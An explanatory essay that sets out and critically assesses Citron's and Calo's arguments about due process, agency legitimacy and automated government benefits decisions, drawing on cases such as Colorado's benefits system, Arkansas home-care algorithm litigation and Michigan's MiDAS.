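# Danielle Citron and Ryan Calo on Automated Government and Due Process

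## What the law asks of an agency, and how software came to make its decisions

Danielle Keats Citron and Ryan Calo are American law professors who write about how new technology affects legal protections. Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that the software government agencies use to decide people's cases defeats the procedures that protect people from wrong decisions, and she proposed new procedures to replace them. She and Calo published *The Automated Administrative State* in 2021, when she was at the University of Virginia and he was at the University of Washington. They argued that agencies which hand decisions to software they do not understand give up the expertise and discretion that justify their power.

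Both arguments start from what American law already expected of agencies. An agency is a government body, such as a state welfare department or the federal Social Security Administration, that handles the details of carrying out a statute. It adopts general rules, which is called rulemaking. It also decides individual cases on their facts, which is called adjudication. For example, it may decide whether an applicant gets food stamps (federal help with buying food) or whether a patient keeps Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes). People have different protections in rulemaking and adjudication.

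### Individual cases and general rules

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution forbid the federal government and the states to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, which in practice means fair procedure. The government must give people notice of what it intends to do to them and on what grounds, in time for them to respond. It must also give them a hearing, where they can contest the decision before an impartial decision maker. Two tax disputes from Denver settled when a person is entitled to notice and a hearing.

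In the earlier case, *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and charged each owner of an adjoining lot a share of the cost. A published notice promised to hear any owner who objected in writing within thirty days. The owners filed long objections, arguing among other things that their lots had gained less from the paving than the city was charging. The city council then met without telling them, recorded that nobody had complained about how the city's board of public works had divided the cost, and confirmed the board's division. Justice William Moody held the tax void. When a legislature lets a lesser body decide who pays and how much, he wrote, the taxpayer must have a hearing before the tax becomes final, and filing written objections is not a hearing. The owner must be able to support the objections "by argument however brief" and, if need be, by informal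 proof. Moody also held that the city owed the owners no hearing on whether to pave the street at all.

The later dispute arose when two state boards raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent. A company that owned real estate there sued because it had not been given a hearing first, and it lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bi-Metallic Investment Company v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had dissented in *Londoner*, assumed that no property owner had been heard and still found no violation of due process. He reasoned that the state could have doubled the tax rate by statute without hearing each taxpayer, and that raising every valuation at once was no different. When a rule covers more than a few people, he wrote, giving everyone a direct voice in it is impracticable, and their protection lies in their power, "immediate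 or remote", over those who make the rule. He distinguished *Londoner* as a case about a small number of people who were "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds".

The same distinction applies within a welfare program. When Citron wrote, federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A claimant can demand a hearing on whether she fits one of the exceptions, because that depends on her own circumstances, but not on whether three months is too short.

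Holmes's reasoning suits an elected legislature better than an agency, whose staff voters cannot remove. Yet the courts extended it to agencies. FindLaw's *Procedural Due Process Under the Fifth Amendment* explains that an agency need not hold a hearing before it issues general regulations. Congress supplied a substitute in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, a compromise that followed the rapid growth of agencies under Franklin Roosevelt. The act governs how federal agencies make rules and decisions and how courts review them, and the states have similar acts. For most binding rules, an agency must follow a procedure called notice and comment. It publishes a draft, invites the public to respond, then issues a final rule that answers the comments and explains its basis. Citron describes this chance to take part as the accepted replacement for individual hearings.

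The APA's broad definition of a rule covers any agency statement of "future effect designed to implement, interpret, or prescribe law or policy". The act does not require notice and comment for interpretative rules, which clarify existing requirements without adding binding ones, or for general statements of policy. It also exempts matters of public benefits, although Congress and the federal agencies have overridden that exemption for programs such as Medicaid and food stamps. State procedure acts apply when a state runs such a program, and they usually require a state agency to let the public comment when it creates a new rule or substantially changes its reading of an old one.

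### How much hearing a person gets

*Londoner* left open how elaborate a hearing must be. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court set a demanding standard for people living on public benefits. New York City residents on welfare had sued over the way officials cut off their payments, and Justice William Brennan framed the question as whether the state must hold an evidentiary hearing before stopping them. The officials offered an informal review beforehand and a full hearing afterwards. The trial court thought that was not enough for a person in "brutal need", a phrase the Supreme Court repeated.

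Brennan's majority agreed that the hearing must come before benefits stop. In the passage that the Constitutional Law Reporter reproduces, the majority reasoned that a dismissed official or a contractor who loses government work can usually survive until the dispute ends, but an eligible welfare recipient may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits".

A *Goldberg* hearing lets recipients present evidence and cross-examine the witnesses against them before an impartial decision maker. According to a case summary reprinted by Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, the decision maker must rely only on the legal rules and the evidence presented at the hearing, and must give reasons and identify the evidence behind the decision. The decision maker need not write a full judicial opinion. Federal regulations hold state Medicaid agencies to the *Goldberg* standard.

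A hearing is of little use to someone who does not know what to contest, so the courts also have standards for notice. The agency must give notice in a form "reasonably calculated" to inform the person. Citron, drawing on earlier cases and on the administrative law scholar Jerry Mashaw, says that adequate notice includes the issues the agency will decide, the evidence for its position and how it will reach the decision.

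Six years after *Goldberg* the Court declined to extend the same protection to everyone who receives a government payment. George Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability benefits without a prior hearing and, as the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)* remarks, had good reason to think that *Goldberg* decided his case. The Court ruled against him by six votes to two. A person need not be poor to receive disability benefits, most of the evidence came from medical reports, and Eldridge could have a full hearing later. In reaching that result the justices set out the test that courts still use to decide how much procedure is due. They weigh three things:

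1. the private interest at stake, meaning how much the person stands to lose;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and how far additional or different safeguards would probably reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including what the additional safeguards would cost.

The *Mathews* test gives its factors no fixed weights, so a court can use it to require a full hearing or a much more limited procedure. As part of her larger argument about software, Citron argues that the test miscounts the costs and benefits of examining a computer program.

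### Why agencies have the power to decide

An agency needs more than proper procedure to justify its authority. The Constitution gives "all legislative powers" to Congress, and critics have long argued that Congress may not delegate them. They also object that an agency that makes, enforces and interprets rules combines powers that the Constitution keeps in separate branches. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down two broad grants of power to the Roosevelt administration as improper delegations, but few such challenges have succeeded since.

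Under current doctrine, Congress can delegate authority to an agency if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This requirement is easy to meet. Calo and Citron give the example of the Federal Trade Commission, whose statute grants it authority over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" across most of the economy in roughly those words.

The reason for this leniency matters more to the 2021 article than the test itself. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), which upheld the commission that writes federal sentencing guidelines, the Court said that in an increasingly complex society Congress "simply cannot do its job absent an ability to delegate power". A few hundred legislators and their staff cannot master railways, disease control and nuclear energy, keep up with changes in each, and deal with unusual cases. An agency can build up that knowledge and adjust as conditions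 change. Citron quotes James Landis, an early defender of the agencies, who thought expertise came from working on one problem "fifty-two weeks a year, year after year". Under what Calo and Citron call the functionalist justification, agencies may hold delegated power because they have expertise and flexibility that legislatures lack.

Courts relied on much the same reasoning when they deferred to agencies, that is, when they gave weight to an agency's judgment instead of deciding the question afresh. As Calo and Citron described the law in 2021, the weight depended on what the agency had judged:

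- **The meaning of a statute.** Under *Chevron* (1984), if Congress had not clearly settled a point in the statute that an agency administered, a court accepted the agency's reading so long as it was reasonable.
- **The meaning of the agency's own rules.** Under *Auer* (1997), the agency's reading generally prevailed unless it was clearly erroneous. *Kisor* (2019) narrowed this to rules that are genuinely ambiguous, and to readings on which the agency has relevant expertise and has used appropriate judgment.
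- **Questions where the agency has expertise but no clear enforcement authority.** Under *Skidmore* (1944), a court gives the agency's interpretation as much weight as its persuasiveness earns.
- **Facts and reasons.** Under the APA, a court upholds an agency's findings and reasoning unless substantial evidence is lacking or the decision is otherwise arbitrary or capricious.

In *Mathews* the Court extended deference to agencies' procedures as well. It said that judges must give substantial weight to officials' good-faith belief that their procedures are fair, even though judges ordinarily decide constitutional questions for themselves.

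The Supreme Court overruled one of these doctrines, *Chevron*, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

### The arrival of the software

Agencies began using computers to help their staff in the 1970s. They turned to automated decisions on a large scale after the budget shortfalls of the 1990s, mainly to cut costs, as computing got cheaper and the internet spread. Texas projected that its automated benefits system would let it cut 60 percent of the workers who decide who qualifies for aid within two years. Florida cut the workforce of its Department of Children and Families by 43 percent after automating. Supporters also promised that a program would apply a rule the same way in every case, and that applicants would no longer have to visit an office.

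Citron reported that by 2008 every state had automated a significant part of its public benefits work, and more than fifty federal agencies were using programs that match or search databases. In a 2020 survey that Calo and Citron cite, David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues found that 64 federal agencies, 45 percent of those they examined, were planning, testing or using artificial intelligence. Citron found that private vendors typically built the systems she studied, often with help from government programmers, whereas Engstrom and colleagues found that agencies themselves had built just over half of the AI applications in their survey.

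Citron and Calo (2019) slightly overstate the change when they write, in *The Automated Administrative State*, a blog post whose title they reused for the article, that computers assisted officials in the twentieth century and make the decisions in the twenty-first. In several of the largest systems in Citron's own account, an eligibility worker still issues the final decision.

Citron sorts the systems first by how they work. A rules-based system applies written policy to the facts of a case. Programmers translate the policy into code and store it in decision tables, and a rules engine supplies the logic for applying it. Her main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which determines eligibility for Medicaid, food stamps and other welfare benefits. A data-matching system compares two or more databases and estimates whether two records belong to the same person. The Federal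 Parent Locator Service compares child-support orders with a national list of newly hired employees to find parents who owe money. A data-mining system searches large databases for patterns and correlations, as the Terrorist Surveillance Program did with Americans' telephone and email records to list people who fitted a terrorist profile. Citron has no separate category for machine learning, in which a program derives a way of deciding from past data, but it is closest to data mining.

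Citron also classifies automated systems by what they leave for people to do. In a fully automated system, nobody intervenes between the data and the decision. For instance, software enrolls children in free school lunches by matching pupils' names with the names of families on certain public benefits. In a mixed system, the software proposes or makes a decision and a person reviews it or hears appeals. Sometimes the person is involved only after the decision. If a doctor bills Medicaid for twelve services and the state normally covers ten, the system pays for ten without checking for exceptional circumstances, and the doctor can then ask an official to reconsider. In Colorado, Texas, California and Florida, an eligibility worker reviewed the software's recommendation before the decision was final. Citron also counts as mixed the websites that tell people which benefits they might qualify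 for, though these only advise.

A single system can fall on both sides of this division. In Florida's online benefits system, ACCESS, eligibility workers interviewed applicants by telephone and decided for themselves whether hardship justified extending cash aid past the usual time limit. But everyone had to apply through an online form, and in 2005 its menu had no option for relatives seeking benefits on a child's behalf, though state law entitled them to apply. These relatives could not apply, and because no worker saw their cases, no worker could overrule the form.

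## Citron's 2008 argument: software defeats notice, hearings and public rulemaking

Colorado launched its benefits system in September 2004, after a twenty-day pilot in a few counties. Citron, using the state's notes of its corrections, reports that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system by April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer if they exceeded income and asset limits that no federal or state law authorised. Another refused Medicaid to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". People with past drug problems lost food stamps that Colorado law allowed them. Some mistakes favoured claimants, such as giving food stamps to college students who did not work the twenty hours a week that federal law required.

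Colorado got about 2.93 percent of its food-stamp decisions wrong before the launch and 7.42 percent wrong in 2005, when the national rate was 5.48 percent. Citron attributes many of the system's errors to miscoded rules. State auditors who sampled cases found at least one error in 72 percent of food-stamp applications and 41 percent of Medicaid cases. Newspapers reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, but programmers did not fix the rule until March 2007. Citron accepts that Colorado was a worst case, but she worries more about systems that fail less spectacularly, because nobody looks for their illegal rules.

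Citron traces such errors to the translation of policy into code. Programmers often know little about welfare law and have reason to prefer yes-or-no questions, and programming languages have smaller vocabularies than English. The three-month limit on food stamps is easy to code, but its nested exceptions are not, so a programmer may be tempted to leave them out. Sometimes officials are at fault, when a system automates shortcuts that front-line staff have adopted without any public procedure.

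Other states had similar trouble. A 2007 audit of the Texas system found wrong food-stamp decisions in four of six test cases. A class action in California alleged that software had cancelled Medicaid for more than 5,000 people because they had missed an annual review that no law required of them.

### A wrong fact or a wrong rule

Citron illustrates the effect on a claimant with an imagined case based on questions the Colorado system actually asked. A sixty-year-old woman on food stamps loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law treats her as homeless, even during her stay with her sister, because temporarily staying in someone else's home for up to ninety days does not disqualify her. Homeless people can claim income deductions that may increase their food stamps. An eligibility worker picks the woman's living situation from a list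 and answers whether she is a "beggar". The program classifies her as not homeless, and the worker adopts the result.

The worker may have misunderstood the woman's stay with her sister. That would be a mistake of fact, and under *Londoner* the woman should have a hearing. Or the code may exclude anyone who has stayed with relatives. That would be a new rule, contrary to federal law, and the public should have had a chance to comment before the state applied it. Or the "beggar" question may have decided the case. The worker would then have judged a fact about the woman under a test that appears in no federal or state policy, which could call for both a hearing and public comment. Neither the woman nor the worker can find out which of these happened, so nobody can say what procedure the state owes her.

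The uncertainty may matter less to this woman than to later claimants. Hearing officers usually decide benefits appeals afresh, so if she knows that homelessness is the point in dispute, she can prove where she has been sleeping, cite the ninety-day definition and win, whatever went wrong inside the program. But if a bad rule caused the error, that rule stays in place for everyone else.

### Notices without reasons

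She can only win that way if the notice tells her that homelessness was the issue. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the Colorado system and found that it reported "Eligibility Denied" without indicating whether the reason was income, a family relationship or living arrangements. The state sent denials in cases still awaiting verification, and one family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months. Plaintiffs in Texas and California alleged that benefits had stopped without warning. Some people whom the federal child-support system had mistaken for debtors heard nothing until the state took money from their wages. One man and his lawyer spent more than two months proving that a $206,000 debt was not his.

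In *Cosby v. Ward* (1988), which Citron cites, a federal appeals court found computer-generated notices inadequate because they did not tell claimants that they had failed to meet a rule of thumb. The law of notice therefore already covered much of what she describes. The newer problem was that an agency without an audit trail, meaning a record of the facts and rules behind each decision, might be unable to write a proper notice even if a court ordered one. The designers of the Colorado and Texas systems could have included audit trails but chose not to. The Texas inspector general reported that there was "no way to determine" what information had gone into a benefits decision.

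### Officials who trust the computer

A claimant who reaches a hearing may face an official who trusts the computer's answer. In Colorado, Texas and California, eligibility workers had the final say but still let vast numbers of wrong decisions through. Citron attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. She concludes that a system combining automation with human review differs little in practice from a fully automated one. Ruschemeier and Hondrich have since argued similarly that the legal distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*. The law of impartiality doesn't help the claimant either, because courts generally disqualify decision makers for a personal or financial connection to the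 case, not for trusting a computer.

Colorado does not fit this explanation well, however, because its eligibility workers did not think the program was infallible. They knew it made errors and entered fictitious data to get around them. Officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. Cases could still go wrong because the workers could not correct the code or trace the program's decisions.

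Later experiments also suggest that officials trust automated systems selectively. *'Just like I thought'* (2023) set out two rival predictions about public officials, that they might neglect evidence from outside the computer or that they might hold on to whatever conclusion they already preferred. It found that Dutch police officers using a realistic mock predictive policing system trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgment. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust.

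People who weighed a prediction about a teacher's performance against contrary evidence were no more likely to follow an algorithm than to follow a human expert. More troublingly, they were selective, tending to follow either one when it predicted that a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority would perform poorly.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with US Army cadets at West Point. Members of the public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9 percent of trials, and cadets in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

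Automation bias does exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of it in decisions made with AI, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Earlier studies reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) suggest that complex tasks and time pressure increase reliance on the computer. A busy benefits office has both. Its workers may also have less basis for questioning the computer than a police officer with a hunch, especially if they no longer know the rules. Citron predicted that staff who saw themselves as data processors would stop learning the rules. Shorey (2025), in *AI and Government Workers*, similarly warns that tools such as eligibility algorithms can erode institutional knowledge. But the experiments studied police officers and cadets, not hearing officers, so they did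 not test Citron's claim about hearings, which remains a plausible inference.

### The price of an expert

An expert could analyze the code and tell the hearing officer what it does. Citron expects courts applying the *Mathews* test to refuse this because the expert would cost far more than one person's benefits are worth. She thinks they would be miscalculating.

Citron contrasts the expert's review with the procedure at issue in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), where nine students facing short suspensions from school sought full evidentiary hearings. Nine hearings would have cost little, but every later suspension would have needed one too, and the Supreme Court refused to require them. Most procedures add a cost in every case, while the cost of examining a program falls mainly on the first. Once programmers correct the error that the expert finds, the correction protects every later claimant at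 almost no extra cost.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that an expert review costs $200,000 and a coding error costs each victim $2,400. For a single claimant, the review fails the test because the state would spend $200,000 to protect $2,400. If correcting the error spares 84 people, it saves $201,600, which is more than the review costs. But the expert might find nothing. If the chance of finding the error is only one in four, the correction must be able to spare at least 334 people for the expected saving to exceed the cost. Colorado's system made up to 11,000 errors a month, so a single bad rule there could easily have harmed that many. Citron adds that a court should discount future savings.

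But under *Mathews*, the risk of error in "the generality of cases", not the rare exceptions, shapes the rules of due process. A court could therefore count all 84 victims without changing the test. This is a good answer to any claim that the formula is defective, and Citron leaves room for it when she says that the test overstates the burden unless the court considers the "entire run of cases". A court that counts future costs, as in *Goss*, has no good reason to ignore future savings. Her criticism is better read as a warning about how judges will weigh costs and benefits, though she cites no case in which a court refused a review of code because of its cost. The same passage in *Mathews* could also hurt claimants. If a program is right about almost everyone but wrong about women with cervical cancer, a court might treat those women as the rare exceptions.

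A government could also argue that a programming error is an accident and that compensation afterwards is enough. The Supreme Court accepted that argument in *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), after prison guards lost materials that a prisoner had ordered by post, because a state cannot hold a hearing before a "random and unauthorized act" that it cannot foresee. Citron relies instead on *Zinermon v. Burch* (1990), where a mental hospital had admitted a man as a voluntary patient when its officials knew or should have known that he could not give informed consent. The hospital could foresee that problem among people seeking treatment for mental illness, so it owed him a hearing before admitting him. Citron argues that programming errors are just as predictable and that the agency controls the system.

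Foreseeability does not fully distinguish the two cases, because a prison can also predict that its guards will lose some mail. A stronger point for Citron is that the state installs a coded rule and applies it to everyone who meets its conditions, so the rule is neither random nor one employee's lapse.

### Rules that the public never sees

Citron regards the programmers as making rules because their code settles large numbers of future cases, which fits the APA's broad definition of a rule. She argues that this is so even if the agency never meant to change its policy, because courts look at what agencies do. In *United States Telephone Association v. FCC* (1994), a federal appeals court found that an agency had in effect adopted a rule by following a mere policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases.

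The comparison is imperfect, because that agency had at least written down the policy it was following. Public comment would also be an odd remedy for the rule on cancer patients, because Colorado could not lawfully have adopted that rule with or without it. The argument works better for choices the law leaves open. If Colorado had publicly proposed asking food-stamp claimants whether they were beggars, it would have had to defend a question that dismayed many of its own eligibility workers.

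The public could not read the rules in the software, so it could not object to them. Texas refused a request for the data model of its benefits system, saying that source code (the programmers' instructions) was not public information. The state's attorney general agreed, on the grounds that release would reveal confidential information about clients. Citron replies that the rules and logic of such a program contain no client data. A private vendor might have a better case for keeping trade secrets, but state employees wrote Colorado's decision tables. When Citron requested those tables and the programmers' notes, she received only the list of corrections.

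Secrecy also weakens the other checks. Agency heads answer to an elected president or governor, but they cannot approve or reject changes they cannot see. Judges expect an agency to have recorded its reasons when it acted and do not accept explanations devised later, but programmers typically leave no such record. Citron concludes that courts owe no deference to policy written in code, but she fears it will receive a great deal in practice because hardly anyone can find it.

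Software can also influence policy before anyone writes the code. A legal services worker told Citron that technology specialists in Massachusetts had talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

### Technological due process

Lawyers can use the article in court, as one in Arkansas later did for his complaint, but most of Citron's proposals are for agencies to carry out before anyone sues. She says agencies should first ask whether to automate at all. She borrows a distinction between rules, such as a fifty-mile-an-hour speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Software suits rules, where consistency matters more than judgment. An agency should keep a person in charge where the law says that an official "may" act, or where claimants can cite circumstances that no programmer could anticipate. This would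 preserve discretion, but the agency would lose some of the staff savings that made automation attractive. It would also leave room for human prejudice, which Citron would limit by having the software prompt officials to record their reasons and the weight they gave each factor.

Citron would require agencies that automate to keep an audit trail showing who entered each fact and which rule the program applied at each step. The homeless woman could then learn from her notice that the program had excluded her for staying with a relative. Building in an audit trail costs money at the start but little afterwards, and Australia had already adopted the practice. Citron also hopes that audit trails would make hearing officers more critical of the computer. The Dutch police experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since explanations did not change the officers' trust, but a claimant can use the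 record either way.

Citron would require hearing officers to take training on automation bias and to explain in detail any reliance on a computer's decision. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that social accountability reduces the bias, which gives the written explanations some support. For the training, Citron cites work by Linda Skitka and colleagues, who studied automation bias in aviation. The training is fairly cheap, but the explanations take time at every hearing, and she does not estimate how much.

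Citron proposes that vendors publish their source code as a substitute for public rulemaking, and suggests that the federal government make this a condition of its technology funding. She would allow exceptions for security systems such as the "No Fly" list. Publication would let outsiders find unlawful rules. But a systems analyst told her that Colorado's code would be slow and expensive to decipher even if it were published, so advocacy groups would have to pay experts to do it.

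Publication might also force agencies into endless rulemaking over every choice a programmer made. Citron answers that agencies can correct plain mistakes without it. They would need notice and comment only when the code went beyond a permissible interpretation of the existing rule, as the question about begging arguably did.

Testing is the most practical of Citron's proposals. Independent policy experts would write hypothetical cases with known correct answers, and the agency would run them before launch, during implementation and after every change in policy. Contracts could require a system to pass before the state accepts it. Citron suggests that agencies might keep the details confidential so that vendors cannot program for the test. The main expense is writing good cases, but the Texas audit suggests that even a few can reveal errors, since six exposed four wrong decisions. Tests cannot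 show whether the public would object to a policy that the code applies correctly, so Citron also proposes review boards where claimants and other interested people could comment on a system's design, much as Denver's Welfare Reform Board gave welfare recipients a voice alongside businesses and service providers. She admits that finding the right membership and duties for these boards would take some experimentation.

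Finally, Citron suggests that agencies consider not automating interpretative rules and policy statements, which the public has had no formal chance to debate. This would keep programmers from turning informal guidance into binding rules. Applied strictly, the suggestion would leave agencies with little to automate, because putting any policy into code involves some interpretation, as Citron accepts.

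## Calo and Citron's 2021 argument: agencies that automate give up the reason for their power

Citron's 2008 proposals aim to recover protections that people had when officials decided their cases. By 2021 Calo and Citron thought this aim was too narrow. They reviewed thirty years of writing about government computers, including their own, and found the same approach in nearly all of it. A machine takes over a person's job, a legal protection stops working, and a scholar proposes a change to the law or the software to restore it.

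They object that this approach takes the agency's authority for granted. A claimant who got a clear notice and a fair hearing would learn why a program cut her benefits, but not why the agency deserves the power to cut them. The approach also assumes the old standard of service was good enough, when better tools might justify asking more of government.

Their own argument has two premises and a conclusion:

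1. Legislatures may delegate power to agencies because agencies have expertise, the flexibility to respond to change and the discretion to treat unusual cases differently. Courts defer to agencies for much the same reasons.
2. Agencies that automate in the way they have done so far give these qualities up. Officials do not understand the programs, so they cannot explain or correct them, and once a policy is in code they cannot adjust it to a person or a new situation.
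3. Automation of this kind therefore weakens the case for delegating power to agencies and for deferring to them.

Calo and Citron distinguish this argument from the familiar complaint that government relies too much on private contractors. A contractor's staff can still know the subject, use judgment and give reasons. Calo and Citron think the software agencies have bought can do almost none of this. They write that "a Congress of machines has no need for a middle person," and ask why Congress should not hire the software vendors itself.

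That last step goes too far. Under the Constitution, the executive branch carries out the laws, so Congress could not run such a contract itself. Somebody would also have to specify the program, test it and hear appeals, which is agency work. But the second premise, a claim about what agencies have done, does not depend on this step. Calo and Citron support it mainly with lawsuits.

### Arkansas

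Arkansas lets Medicaid recipients with serious physical disabilities live at home with paid help instead of moving to a nursing home. Until 2016 nurses interviewed them, filled in a 286-question survey and decided how many hours of help they needed, up to 56 a week. The state's Department of Human Services then had an algorithm set the hours, which officials said would be cheaper and would avoid the favouritism nurses might show. The algorithm, which the state licensed from a nonprofit coalition called InterRAI, sorted people into 23 categories, and a software vendor's program used it to calculate their weekly hours.

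Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyer who drew on Citron's 2008 article, worked out what the program was doing by comparing its code and handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who sought his help. The program recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. It gave a person with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same hours of home care as a person with quadriplegia alone. The Markup (2020) reported that the vendor had also failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' leaflet *ARChoices*, the director of the responsible division and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm.

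Calo and Citron write that the people De Liban represented in federal court had lost 43 percent of their hours on average, which would leave someone on the maximum with about 32 hours a week. But a summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's 2017 majority opinion in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* presents that figure as an allegation by the seven plaintiffs in a later state suit.

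Calo and Citron also write that the change harmed about 47 percent of Arkansas Medicaid recipients. Their source is an interview with De Liban about the home-care programme, which served 8,800 people according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Forty-seven percent of 8,800 is about 4,100, close to the "4,000 cuts" in the title of the Legal Aid leaflet, so the figure almost certainly applies to people in the programme, not everyone on Medicaid. Some people's hours also went up.

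In 2016, De Liban sued first in federal court on behalf of Bradley Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs. In an early order in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), Judge D. P. Marshall of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas dismissed Ledgerwood's claims for lack of standing. He stopped the department from reducing Jacobs's benefits before trial but declined to halt the assessment tool or the programme.

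At the trial that October, De Liban asked Brant Fries, the algorithm's author, to work through Jacobs's case by hand. Fries found that the system had made a mistake, and the state's lawyer admitted it. Fries said there were probably others but offered no systematic way to find them. This is Calo and Citron's best evidence, because the department had been using the algorithm to decide how much care disabled people received, and according to Jacobs's lawyers, nobody there caught the error until the lawsuit.

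Calo and Citron describe the outcome too broadly, however, when they write that the judge barred the department from automating home-care decisions until it could explain them. According to the court's final judgment in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the injunction gave Jacobs complete relief on her claims about notice. The department won on her claim that the system lacked ascertainable standards, meaning standards people could find out and compare with the decision. The judge dismissed her claims about hearings without deciding them.

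Finding the error in this case was also expensive. The docket in Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016) lists an award of $83,787.30 to Jacobs's side for depositions and 378.9 hours of legal work. That is a lot to spend on one person's care hours, but it comes to about $21 each for 4,000 people, which supports Citron's argument that courts should count everyone a correction could help.

The department kept using the algorithm, so De Liban sued in state court in 2017 on behalf of the seven recipients. He argued that the department had broken the state's Administrative Procedure Act by failing to tell the public that an algorithm would replace nurses' judgment. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reported that the state's Supreme Court had unanimously upheld a temporary order protecting the seven. In May 2018 Judge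 Wendell Griffen barred the method for everyone until the department adopted it properly.

The department responded with an emergency rule that let it continue. Griffen held the department in contempt of court, and Calo and Citron quote his description of the rule as "deliberate and calculated disobedience". They do not mention that the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed him, with two justices dissenting (*Proceedings of April 18, 2019*, 2019). The majority held that the emergency rule complied with his order.

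By then the department had invited public comments, held five hearings and adopted a permanent rule. Griffen lifted his ban on the algorithm in October 2018, and the department replaced it with a different method in January 2019. The Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the department's remaining appeal in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)* (2019) because nothing was left to decide. In 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000 to settle another suit over reduced and terminated care in the programme, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

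The state case supports Calo and Citron's complaint about earlier scholarship more strongly than they recognise. After the public was able to comment, as Citron had asked for in 2008, the department could use its algorithm again, though the procedure did not require any official to understand it.

### Idaho, Houston and Michigan

Idaho's health and welfare agency built its own tool to set budgets for disabled Medicaid recipients. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked why its clients' support had fallen, the agency called the method a trade secret. The employees the ACLU later questioned under oath each said somebody else was responsible for it. According to Calo and Citron's account of the 2016 ruling, more than 18 percent of the records used to build the tool were incomplete or unbelievable, and the agency knew that up to 15 percent of recipients would not get enough money.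 The court held that the tool arbitrarily deprived people of property. The state's notices also violated due process because they did not explain the reductions, according to *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*.

The Idaho case shows that an agency can fail to understand a program it built itself. The judge urged the two sides to agree on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly, and he wanted a robust appeals process for the errors that would remain. He did not conclude that the agency should stop using software.

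A Houston school district rated teachers with a private vendor's algorithm, which compared the growth in their pupils' test scores with the state average. The district first used the ratings to award bonuses and later to decide whose contracts to end. It never audited the ratings. Teachers could not check their scores because the vendor kept its method secret, and one wrong score could alter every other teacher's.

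In 2017, the court refused to reject the teachers' procedural due process claim without a trial, and the two sides settled later that year. Calo and Citron write, less exactly, that the court found a due process violation. The court rejected a separate claim that the ratings were too irrational to use at all, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". A public body can therefore use a rather inaccurate algorithm if it gives people a fair way to challenge the results. That is a much lower standard than the expertise on which Calo and Citron base an agency's authority.

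Michigan's unemployment agency spent about $45 million on a system called MiDAS, which went live in 2013 and was supposed to eliminate 400 jobs, a third of the staff. MiDAS looked for fraud partly by averaging a person's income over a quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the other seven. MiDAS would spread the $6,000 over all thirteen weeks, about $460 a week, and treat her reports of no income as fraud.

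The agency then demanded repayment with a 400 percent penalty and interest. It sent accusations through a web portal that many people did not check, and took money from their wages, tax refunds and bank accounts.

Calo and Citron give inconsistent error rates for MiDAS. They write that only 7 percent of those accused had committed fraud, which implies that 93 percent of the accusations were false. Elsewhere they write that at least 90 percent of the findings were inaccurate, that the system was wrong 85 percent of the time, and that the agency reversed 64 percent of the cases it reviewed. These percentages may count different groups of cases, but Calo and Citron do not explain what each one measures. The 64 percent figure is the safest to use because it describes what the agency did after its own review. Even that reversal rate is terrible for a system that accused at least 34,000 people.

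In 2017 the agency settled one class action by agreeing to review MiDAS's fraud findings and stop collecting money based on them. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court allowed people to seek damages from the state for violating their due process rights, and the state settled that suit for $20 million.

MiDAS fits the claim about lost discretion well, since nobody asked whether a person had misreported income on purpose. It fits the claim about lost expertise less well, because the agency's officials knew enough to understand the averaging formula and see its error within a minute, but they did not check.

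### From state software to federal power

Calo and Citron acknowledge that lawsuits probably expose the worst systems, but add that the known failures might be a small part of the total. They also grant that courts stopped some of these systems, so judges can still oversee automation to some degree. Most of their cases involve state agencies, but their theory is mostly about Congress and federal agencies. In a footnote, they call the link between the cases and the theory speculative. It requires either that state agencies get their legitimacy the same way federal ones do, or that federal automation has similar problems.

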